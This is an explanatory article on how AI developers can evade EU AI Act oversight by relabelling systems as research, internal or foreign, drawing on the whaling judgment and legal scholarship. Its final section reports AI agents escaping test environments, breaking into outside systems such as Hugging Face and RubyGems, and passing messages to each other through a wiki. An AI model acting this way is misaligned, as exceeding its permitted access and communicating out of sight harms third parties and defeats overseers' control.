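# How AI Developers Leave Oversight by Changing a System's Declared Status or Jurisdiction, and What Stops Them

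## How can an AI system leave oversight without being changed?

Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity so that lighter rules apply while its substance stays the same. Shipowners do this when they register a vessel in a country they have little other connection to, and banks and multinational companies do it when they choose where to book their business. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it can take very little effort. A company can sometimes take an AI system out of a rule's reach by describing it differently or running it from another country, without changing the software.

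An AI system can leave oversight without being changed because every rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. Common triggers for AI rules are the sale of a system, its use for a particular purpose, its degree of autonomy, the amount of computation used to train it, and the territory where its customers are. Regulators seldom observe these facts directly, so they usually start from the system's declared status, meaning what its developer or user says it is, such as a product, research, or a tool for internal use. If the declared status does not meet the trigger, the rule stops applying in practice until somebody checks whether the declaration is accurate. Where the law makes the owner's stated purpose part of the trigger, the rule may also stop applying in law.

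### One program, four descriptions

An imaginary company trains a program to read job applications and rank the candidates, then never changes it. The company could describe the program in at least four ways.

| What the company says | Trigger in doubt | Kind of rule in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We sell hiring software to employers." | None | None; the ordinary product rules apply |
| "We are running a research pilot with a few employers." | Sale or regular use | Rules that exempt research or begin at market launch |
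| "It helps a human recruiter, who decides." | Degree of autonomy | Rules on automated decisions |
| "We run the service from abroad." | Place | Rules tied to a company's or a system's location |

An applicant at the bottom of the ranking is in much the same position under all four descriptions. Whether a description works depends on what the legislature chose as the law's trigger. A company can avoid a ban on fully automated rejections by saying that a human recruiter decides, but not by moving its servers abroad. If the law instead requires a licence from companies established in the country, the company can avoid it by running the system from an establishment abroad, and adding a recruiter makes no difference. A company can also combine descriptions, for example by running a pilot from abroad and sending the results to a recruiter.

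### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, uses almost all of these triggers, so it is the main example from here on. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. Apart from these bans, its heaviest duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, and systems intended for certain sensitive uses in fields such as education, credit and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Lighter disclosure duties cover synthetic media, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses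 the system under its own authority, has fewer duties.

National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone oversees general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this to cases where one company develops the model and another in the same group develops the system, so a group cannot choose its supervisor by splitting the work between subsidiaries. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two figures.

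Only some of these rules apply yet. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 and the disclosure duties since August 2026. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest.

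For the listed uses, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, as stated in writing by the provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider may also itself declare that a listed system is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task like sorting documents into categories. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can ask to see the reasoning.

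The CV ranker would be unlikely to pass this filter, which does not cover systems that profile people. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for employers, concludes that this excludes a substantial proportion of personnel software. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised in the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, also treat the analysis and filtering of applications as one high-risk activity wherever they may restrict someone's access to a job. This function-based test depends on what a system does and how people use it, whatever its owner calls it. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are only a non-binding interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

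### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Lawyers have long distinguished lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion. The company avoids the Act if it decides not to offer its ranker in Europe. It evades the Act if it sells the ranker to European employers and falsely tells the authorities that the program only schedules interviews.

The 2026 amendments also let a company lawfully avoid new duties by leaving a system unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Legislators created this grace period deliberately, so using it does not defeat their aim, although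 a company that rushed out a first copy in November 2027 just to qualify would come close to doing so.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses an older legal term, "avoision", for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Conduct counts as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the company. Suppose a company whose AI system ranks job applicants adds a recruiter who approves every ranking with one click, then argues that a human makes the decisions. The company hasn't lied, but the people the law was meant to protect have gained very little. The condition about intent is the hardest to apply, because a law can have several aims. The AI Act, for example, is meant to protect fundamental rights and promote innovation, so a company can often present its choice as serving one of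 those aims.

### Three tiers of avoision

Yew and colleagues sort the possible moves under the AI Act into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to the company afterwards.

In the scope tier, the company argues that the Act does not apply because its software either is not an "AI system" as the Act defines one or has no relevant connection with the EU market. The ranker run from abroad belongs here, as do some versions of the human recruiter, since the definition refers to a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy. Yew and colleagues compare this to what seed producers did when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. The producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave similar crops that were not legally "genetically modified".

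The exemptions tier covers companies that accept the Act's jurisdiction but claim an exemption. The company might call the ranker a research pilot, for example. The precedent is Japan's "research" whaling, which took about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption. Another exemption is for open-source software, which anyone may use, study and modify. It does not extend to high-risk systems, so the company could not exempt the ranker by publishing its code. For general-purpose models, it lifts some duties but not those on copyright and on summarising the training data, and it is not available to the models the Act treats as most dangerous. Yew and colleagues are concerned that the Act never defines a free and open-source licence exactly. A developer might withhold important parts of a model, or publish one that hardly anyone else can afford to run, and still claim the exemption.

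In the categories tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but argues that its system belongs in a more lightly regulated class. Size thresholds give companies a way to do this. A general-purpose model is classed as carrying "systemic risk", which brings extra notification and security duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can stay under the threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one, or can spread the training over so many machines that nobody can reliably add up the total.

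Roles also matter in the categories tier, because providers have many more obligations than deployers. If an employer sets a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer changes its intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker no longer has that role. Yew and colleagues expect makers to describe their products' purposes narrowly for this reason. The 2026 amendments partly address this concern by requiring the maker to give the new provider documentation and technical access, with fines for refusing. But the duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, so the maker may be able to avoid it by declaring this in a sentence of the product's documentation.

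The taxonomy covers more than relabelling. It also includes changes to the product itself, as when a developer trains a smaller model or the seed producers made different seeds. Such changes take money or effort and sometimes lower the risk, while calling the same ranker a pilot requires almost no work and leaves the risk as it was.

It is also a list of possible manoeuvres. Yew and colleagues wrote that little such conduct had so far been documented under the AI Act, so they relied on precedents from other fields. They added that courts had yet to interpret the Act and might find some of the manoeuvres implausible. One reason for the thin record is surely that the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so companies have little need to escape them before then and nobody can yet have broken them.

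### When does relabelling pay?

The incentive fits in one line. Let C be the compliance cost that a company saves by relabelling, R the cost of the relabelling itself, p the probability that an authority penalises the company, and F the fine. A company that cares only about money will relabel when

C > R + pF

or, put differently, when p is smaller than (C − R) / F.

Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. If the ranker's maker could avoid that cost by spending €50,000 on lawyers and new paperwork, it would save €350,000. With a fine of €15 million, complying is cheaper if the probability of being fined is above 350,000 / 15,000,000, or about 2.3%.

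This threshold is harder for a regulator to reach than it looks, because p is the product of several smaller chances. If an authority examined one such system in ten, rejected the company's label in half of those cases, and imposed a fine in half of the rejections, p would be 2.5%, barely above the threshold. Even examining one in ten would be a lot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendments of July 2026, found that several member states had not yet appointed their authorities.

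The size of the fine is the other uncertain figure. €15 million is the maximum, and if the actual fine were a tenth of that, the break-even probability would rise to 23%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The 2026 amendments extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized business. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is 3%, or €3 million, which raises the break-even probability to almost 12%. The concession protects companies that a €15 million fine could ruin, but it also means that the regulator has to catch them about five times as often to deter them equally.

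The model leaves out many factors, some of which favour compliance and some relabelling. A company that loses the argument must usually still comply, so it pays C on top of the fine. This extra cost hardly matters when the fine is €15 million, but when the fine is €3 million it lowers the break-even point from about 12% to about 10%. Reputation also favours compliance, at least where customers care. A large employer, for example, may refuse to buy hiring software whose legal status is in question. Delay favours relabelling, because a company that relabels can start selling at once. Even if an authority corrects the label two years later, the company keeps two years of customers and experience that a more careful competitor lacks.

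The inequality's hardest omission is sincere doubt about the law. It describes a company that knows which rule applies and weighs the price of escaping it, but many companies will not know. The guidelines are drafts, most of the standards are missing, and no court has ruled on what a "narrow procedural task" is. A developer may call its ranker a preparatory tool because its lawyers honestly read the Act that way, without estimating p. On paper, that declaration looks the same as a cynical one. An authority would have to examine how employers use the ranker to find out whether the label is right, and it would be harder still to find out whether the company believed it.

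## Does calling an AI system research exempt it from the rules?

Calling an AI system research exempts it from the AI Act only if it actually fits one of two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. *Article 2 Scope*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article as adopted in 2024 alongside the relevant recitals, which are explanatory notes that guide courts but do not bind them.

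A company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself, in the EU and for the intended purpose. Either event ends the exemption in Article 2(8). The exemption in Article 2(6), by contrast, applies to systems already in service.

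### What each exemption covers

Suppose the maker of the CV ranker spends three years training it and testing it on old job applications, always intending to sell it. Article 2(8) exempts all of that work. The intention to sell doesn't change this, because Recital 25 expressly mentions product-oriented research. The exemption ends at launch, when the ranker must comply like any other product.

Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but its conditions are much narrower. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (2026), Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis call it the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption. The legal scholar Michèle Finck also separates the two in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). People who speak of "the research exemption" can easily merge them and assume they may use a commercial system indefinitely as long as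 they call the work research, which neither exemption allows.

For Article 2(6), both the development and the use of the system must have science as their sole purpose. Meszaros and colleagues work through several medical examples:

| Example | Developed only for science? | Used only for science? | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in laboratory studies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
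| A hospital's research unit builds a lung cancer system and uses it in routine care | No | No | No |
| A university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research | No | Yes | No |
| Developers begin a melanoma detector for patients, then finish it as a research tool | Not at first | Yes | Unclear |

The purchased system stays under the Act because Recital 25 limits the exemption to systems made for science and leaves any other system that researchers may use subject to the rules. The melanoma detector is a harder case because its developers once had patients in mind, so a literal reading of "sole purpose" excludes it from the exemption. Meszaros and colleagues find that result illogical, and it is hard to see whom it would protect.

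A change of plan in the other direction, from research to sale, matters more for arbitrage. A university may finish a system for research and then find a company willing to pay for it. The Act applies once the system goes on sale, but whether the earlier work also loses its exemption is unclear. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether somebody would then have to check a trained model's compliance back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible.

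The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, so what counts as research already affects their developers.

### Tests on real people

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Without that sentence, a company could use an unfinished system on patients or job applicants indefinitely by describing every use as a test.

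Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows real-world tests of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, before they fully comply. The provider must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions.

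Under these conditions, every applicant in the ranker's "research pilot with a few employers" would have to know about the experiment and agree to it. The company would also need a way to undo any rejection the ranker caused, which is difficult once the employer has hired somebody else.

Whether the exemption applies is less clear when nobody acts on the output. Meszaros and colleagues describe a device in a hospital room that streams consultations to the developer's laboratory, where the system makes predictions that no doctor sees. They conclude that this may still be real-world testing if the system's intended purpose is diagnosis. If the developer were only checking the data link or the system's tolerance of noise, the work might remain exempt development. The equivalent in hiring would be a ranker that scores live applications while recruiters work without it.

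Meszaros and colleagues also imagine a developer that claims to work in a simulation but keeps feeding live data into it, and another that splits a diagnostic platform into three systems, submits only the image-preprocessing part for approved testing, and officially keeps the two diagnostic models in the laboratory. They expect such schemes to fail because, in their view, the Act reaches any system that affects people in the EU. Article 2 is somewhat narrower, covering mainly systems on the market or in service in the EU, deployers based there, and output used there. A silent system may have none of these links, so the outcome could depend on the meaning of "real-world conditions", which the Act leaves undefined.

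Whether a company puts a model into service by using it only on its own premises is a separate question. It became urgent in 2026 after the lab incidents covered in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Too wide for companies?

In 2023, before the AI Act was final, Liane Colonna, an associate professor of law at Stockholm University, asked whether its research exemption was a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage. According to Aalborg University's seminar announcement, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argues that modern research often joins public and private bodies in one project, and that if legislators overlook this, both could use the exemption to shield themselves from regulation.

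Yew and colleagues, citing Colonna, say that the research exemption in Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research. They describe several ways a company could profit from this. It could patent the results of exempt research to keep competitors out, or publish so little that nobody else can reproduce the work. It could also let data and models pass from its research team to its product team without checking where they came from. They note that datasets licensed only for research have sometimes been used commercially.

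The final text supports part of this concern. Article 2(6) does not require researchers to be non-profit or publish their work, and EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research. A company laboratory that builds a model only to study how neural networks process grammar could probably claim the exemption, and there seems little wrong with that.

But the exemption gives a product little protection. Kostov (2026) reads "sole purpose" as the phrase that separates science from product-oriented research. If employers use the ranker to decide whom to interview, its purpose is recruitment, even if its maker also learns from the results. Article 2(8) no longer applies either, because the maker has supplied the ranker to deployers for first use. Leakage does not exempt a product permanently, because Recital 25 requires a product that emerges from exempt research to comply at launch. But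 it can save the company the cost of early compliance and make the product's origins harder to trace.

### Too narrow for universities?

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, have the opposite worry, that the Act can apply to AI research. They circulated an earlier version in 2025 as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*. Their argument starts from Article 2(6), which refers to systems "put into service" but not to systems placed on the market. Machine-learning researchers routinely upload code and models to public platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage this. Anyone in the EU can then download the work, and it makes no difference that the work is free.

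On this view, a doctoral student who publishes a CV ranker alongside a paper may have placed a high-risk system on the market. The student would have the same duties as a company, some of which last throughout the system's life. Even an online demonstration could make a model a regulated system.

Much depends on whether the upload is a "commercial activity". Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, the relevant factors include the regularity of supply, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists are treated as non-commercial. Wernick and Meding favour a wide reading that includes professional activity generally. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights and covers public authorities, which a narrow reading of "commercial" might exempt.

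That argument is weaker than it seems, because a public authority that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service does not mention commercial activity. The Act can therefore cover the authority without "commercial" being read broadly enough to include a student's upload. The student also has another defence, since the listed high-risk uses depend on a system's intended purpose. A ranker published for studying bias in hiring is arguably not a recruitment tool, at least until someone uses it to recruit.

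Academics still have reason to worry, because these points are unsettled and the researcher bears the risk of being wrong. Wernick and Meding concede that research organisations are an unlikely enforcement priority. They expect the damage to come from cautious university lawyers who advise against publication, and they put the probability that the Act will influence research above 50%. Bizzaro and Napolitano expect small research centres without compliance staff to suffer most. Joint projects are also at risk, since Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require a company partner even when the research has no obvious application, and such a partner makes it harder to show that science is the project's "sole purpose".

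Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could partly protect themselves by stating that a system's intended purpose is scientific research, restricting its use by licence, or publishing only the model, since the high-risk duties apply to systems. The two worries are difficult to treat separately because such a statement would help the student, but the ranker's maker could copy it word for word. According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission accepted in late 2025 that both exemptions needed guidelines. An authority would still have to check whether the stated purpose was true, as an international court once did with a whaling fleet's research label.

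### Whaling in the Antarctic

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created the commission that sets catch limits for whales. In 1982 the commission's members voted to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero, beginning in the mid-1980s. Article VIII of the convention lets a government give its nationals special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on conditions that the government thinks fit, and exempts this killing from the rest of the convention. Permit holders must also process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they may sell the meat.

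Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987. Its first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. The second, JARPA II, started in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Its stated aims included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling competition between whale species. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. The Court ruled on the case, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, on 31 March 2014.

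The Court first had to decide how closely it could examine Japan's own description of the programme. It accepted that Article VIII gives a government discretion over permits, but held that a programme's purpose cannot depend only on that government's perception. It therefore applied an objective standard, asking whether the programme's design and implementation, in their use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

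Under this standard, the Court did not have to define scientific research, and it declined to adopt the general criteria that Australia had proposed. It also did not have to establish what Japanese officials privately wanted. The Court reasoned that officials could have other motives as long as the research objectives were enough by themselves to justify the programme. The same approach would help an AI authority that cannot tell whether a company sincerely believes its system is research.

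The Court then compared the programme with its aims. It accepted that some of the data required killing whales, but found little evidence that Japan had seriously considered whether non-lethal methods could replace part of the catch. JARPA II's minke target was roughly double JARPA's, although the two programmes had much in common. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the final scientific review of JARPA's results.

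The sample sizes were a particular weakness. Japan's plan offered a range of possible samples for different measurements, depending on how small a change the scientists wanted to detect and how quickly. The Court found that Japan had not sufficiently explained why it chose the figures that led to 850. Even Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist whom Japan called as an expert, said that Japanese scientists had not always explained their calculations clearly. The targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to measure everything the programme was meant to measure.

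The actual catch raised further doubts. The fleet killed no humpbacks, only 18 fin whales over the first seven seasons, and in some years far fewer minke whales than planned. Japan blamed sabotage by anti-whaling activists, among other causes, but also maintained that the smaller catch could still give meaningful results. The Court observed that, if so, the original targets may have been larger than the research needed. By the time of the case, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales in total and did not address JARPA II's objectives. The programme also had no end date and cooperated little with other research institutions.

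The Court concluded that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, but that its permits were not "for purposes of" scientific research. It found by 12 votes to 4 that Japan had broken the moratorium, and ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and issue no more under the programme. Judge Hisashi Owada dissented, arguing that the convention gave the Court no basis for such a review and that Japan was entitled to a presumption of good faith.

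Japan stopped JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it began a successor programme, NEWREP-A, with an annual target of 333 minke whales, about 60% below the old one. The Court's order did not cover the new programme, although the Court had said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning in any future permits. Japan had meanwhile excluded disputes about living marine resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It left the whaling commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but ended its Antarctic hunt. The judgment had made the research label harder to maintain, and Japan no longer needed the label once it left the treaty.

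### What an equivalent test for AI would examine

An authority could first ask the ranker's maker for its research protocol. A protocol written before the pilot would name a question, the data needed to answer it and a stopping date. The company's claim to be doing research would be weak if it wrote the protocol only after receiving the authority's letter. The authority could then ask why the study needed real applicants, much as the Court asked about non-lethal methods. If old applications would answer the question, the company would have to give another reason for running the pilot live.

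Scale is the factor an authority can best check with arithmetic. Suppose the stated aim is to find out whether the ranker recommends men and women for interview at different rates. A study needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. A pilot that ranked 200,000 applicants would be about 90 times as large as necessary.

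A company could answer that it wanted to detect a much smaller difference. Distinguishing 20% from 21% would require roughly 25,600 people per group, or about 51,000 in all. The authority would have to ask why that precision mattered, as with Japan's whale samples. The calculation is less useful when the company says it is training the system, because more data often improves a model and there is no natural sample size. The authority would then have to rely more on other evidence.

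Who uses the output may be the best such evidence. The work looks like a study if researchers compare the output with recruiters' decisions afterwards, but recruiters who use it to fill vacancies are using a hiring product, even if somebody also analyses the results. An authority could establish this from access logs and contracts, and could compare the number of active employers with the number in the protocol.

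Revenue is harder to judge. The Court did not object to Japan selling whale meat, but held that Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research justified. The AI Act's "sole purpose" is stricter than the convention's "for purposes of", so an authority could reasonably give income more weight than the Court did. A fee that covers a university's computing costs is not necessarily evidence of a second purpose, but a subscription priced like competing software probably is. Yew and colleagues mention a parallel in US patent law, where several defendants unsuccessfully claimed "experimental use" for activities that increased their revenue.

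Publication is the hardest factor to apply. Colonna has suggested that it would be unfair for organisations to claim the exemption while keeping their results private, and the Court treated JARPA II's limited output as evidence against it. But if Wernick and Meding are right, researchers who publish a working system may lose the exemption. An authority could avoid this conflict by asking for published methods and findings, but not a downloadable system. It should still allow for failed experiments and the time peer review takes. Product development under Article 2(8) needs no publications, so their absence should count only against a company that claims to be doing science.

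## Do the rules cover models tested or used only inside a company?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company that built it. The Act plainly covers some in-house software. If the maker of the CV ranker uses it to choose staff for its own Dublin office, the maker puts a high-risk system into service for its own use and, from December 2027, will have a provider's duties, just as if it had sold the program. Lawyers disagree about the large general-purpose models that AI companies use in their own work, sometimes for months before release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

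Researchers call this internal deployment. It is a hard case because the Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, in which most duties begin when a product reaches the market or its first user. That works for a lawnmower, which can injure few people besides its testers before it is sold. But an unreleased AI model can already write a company's code, run its experiments and help to train its successor. If it gets onto the internet, it can also affect people outside the company.

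*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo 2025, revised January 2026), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal deployment but calls the question open. The answer matters most for models that do AI research, because the models companies use for this are internal ones. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the Act covers internal models, companies that have signed the code would have to test them for this ability.

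### Four routes into the Act

Article 2(1) lists the providers and deployers to whom the Act applies. Pistillo finds four phrases in it that could cover a system used only in-house.

| Wording in Article 2(1) | In-house use it could cover | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | A company gives its staff in the EU a coding agent that it built | The use must be "in the Union" |
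| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | The company supplies the same agent for its own business | This strains the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| "Deployers" established or located in the EU | European staff use an agent built in California | Deployers have few duties |
| "Output" used in the EU | An agent runs in California and its research results go to European colleagues | The company can keep the results out of Europe |

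The first route is the strongest, because the Act defines "putting into service" to include supply for the provider's "own use". The definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between staff and customers.

For the second route, Pistillo borrows from the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation, under which using goods in one's own business counts as a commercial activity. Pistillo acknowledges that if a company places a system on the market by giving it to its own employees, there is hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Legislators presumably meant the two terms to have different meanings.

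The fourth route reaches furthest because it can cover a system that runs entirely outside Europe, but it still requires some European link. A company that kept an agent on American servers, let only American staff use it and sent none of its output to Europe would fall outside all four routes.

### Why systems and models need separate answers

Showing that the Act covers systems used only inside a company would achieve little by itself, because writing code and running machine-learning experiments are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties that would matter in a large AI laboratory are those for general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as assessing the risks, securing the model and reporting serious incidents. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

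The exclusion of research and prototype models from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model points the same way. Pistillo concedes that the text seems at first to leave no doubt, but then offers a way round it:

1. A model by itself can do little, so companies usually build it into a system with access to tools, files and computing power before their staff use it.
2. Giving that system to staff puts it into service.
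3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

If each step holds, the duties for the model begin when staff start using the system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover an in-house tool built on a small specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

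The third step is the most open to challenge. Recitals don't bind courts, and Pistillo relies on that principle elsewhere in the memorandum to reject a broad reading of another recital because it would override an article. A company could make the same objection to Pistillo's use of Recital 97, arguing that a recital cannot cover models that the definition in Article 3 excludes. Pistillo could answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, which is a proper use of a recital.

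Recital 97 also contains an exception, which the memorandum mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that summarises the minutes of staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that writes much of the code for the company's commercial software probably would not. The case is less clear for an agent that designs experiments for a future model, and may depend on how soon that model becomes a product.

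On balance, the exception supports Pistillo's case, because legislators would have had no reason to exempt harmless internal uses if every internal use were already outside the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

### What would remain outside

Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act doesn't cover internal development before any deployment (Article 2(8)) or internal work with systems or models made and used only for science (Article 2(6)).

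In the memorandum, Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to work out the limits of "science". REACH also treats scientific research differently from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo draws two tests from this distinction, the scale of the work and its purpose.

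Some AI research passes both tests. For example, researchers sometimes train a small model to have a particular fault, such as a hidden objective, so they can study that fault safely. Others examine a model's internals to learn how it computes its answers. But making better use of the company's chips, or fixing weaknesses in its current products, would count as product-oriented.

Neither test is easy to apply to an AI laboratory. A test based on scale would deny the research exemption to a project like the Large Hadron Collider, which is enormous but obviously scientific. A test based on purpose is difficult because the purpose can change later, for example when a model devises a new learning method as pure research and the company then builds its next product on that method. The exemption is also unclear when a company puts an ordinary general-purpose model into a system made only for science,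 because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models" and one might be exempt while the other is not.

Pistillo reconciles the provisions by applying them in sequence. A company may develop and test a model without the Act applying. Deployment, inside or outside the company, then brings the system and its model within the Act, unless their sole purpose is science. This order is sensible, but it makes the Act's application depend on when testing ends and use begins. Engineers may start to rely on a model for daily work while colleagues are still testing it, and the company can describe that whole period as testing. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, treats both the initial training of a model and its later refinement as exempt. The memorandum itself leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all of these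 activities.

### Agents outside the laboratory

These questions were mostly theoretical until 2026, when AI agents from four companies reached systems belonging to outside organisations during training or testing. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task with many steps without a person directing each one.

| Developer | Who was affected | When it happened or became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
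| OpenAI | RubyGems, a public registry of software packages | Happened in May; public in September |
| OpenAI | A dormant German-language wiki | Happened in spring; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | Happened in July; OpenAI disclosed it that month |
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | Public in summer |
| Meta | Operators of outside systems | Public in summer |
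| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

In the most serious of OpenAI's known cases, its models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

*OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the RubyGems registry suspended new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. The agents' aims are less clear. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks and public information. The independent researchers who revealed the incident said that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

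Agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the wiki over two months and used its pages to pass messages to one another. Google's case came to light last. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating this access as within the scope of the exercise. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by the legal writer Zhang Ying on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Meta's Muse Spark model had also broken into outside systems during an evaluation.

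Pistillo's chronology does not settle whether the Act covers these incidents. An evaluation sounds like exempt testing under Article 2(8). But if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work, the company had arguably deployed it, and a later evaluation would not remove it from the Act's scope. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but these incidents may not count as such testing. The companies had planned tests in closed environments, and the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to describe an experiment intended to take place outside a laboratory. Under this text, a company could argue that it has fewer duties because its agents reached real systems by accident, which would be a strange result.

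### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, asking about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and then sent both companies requests.

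In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

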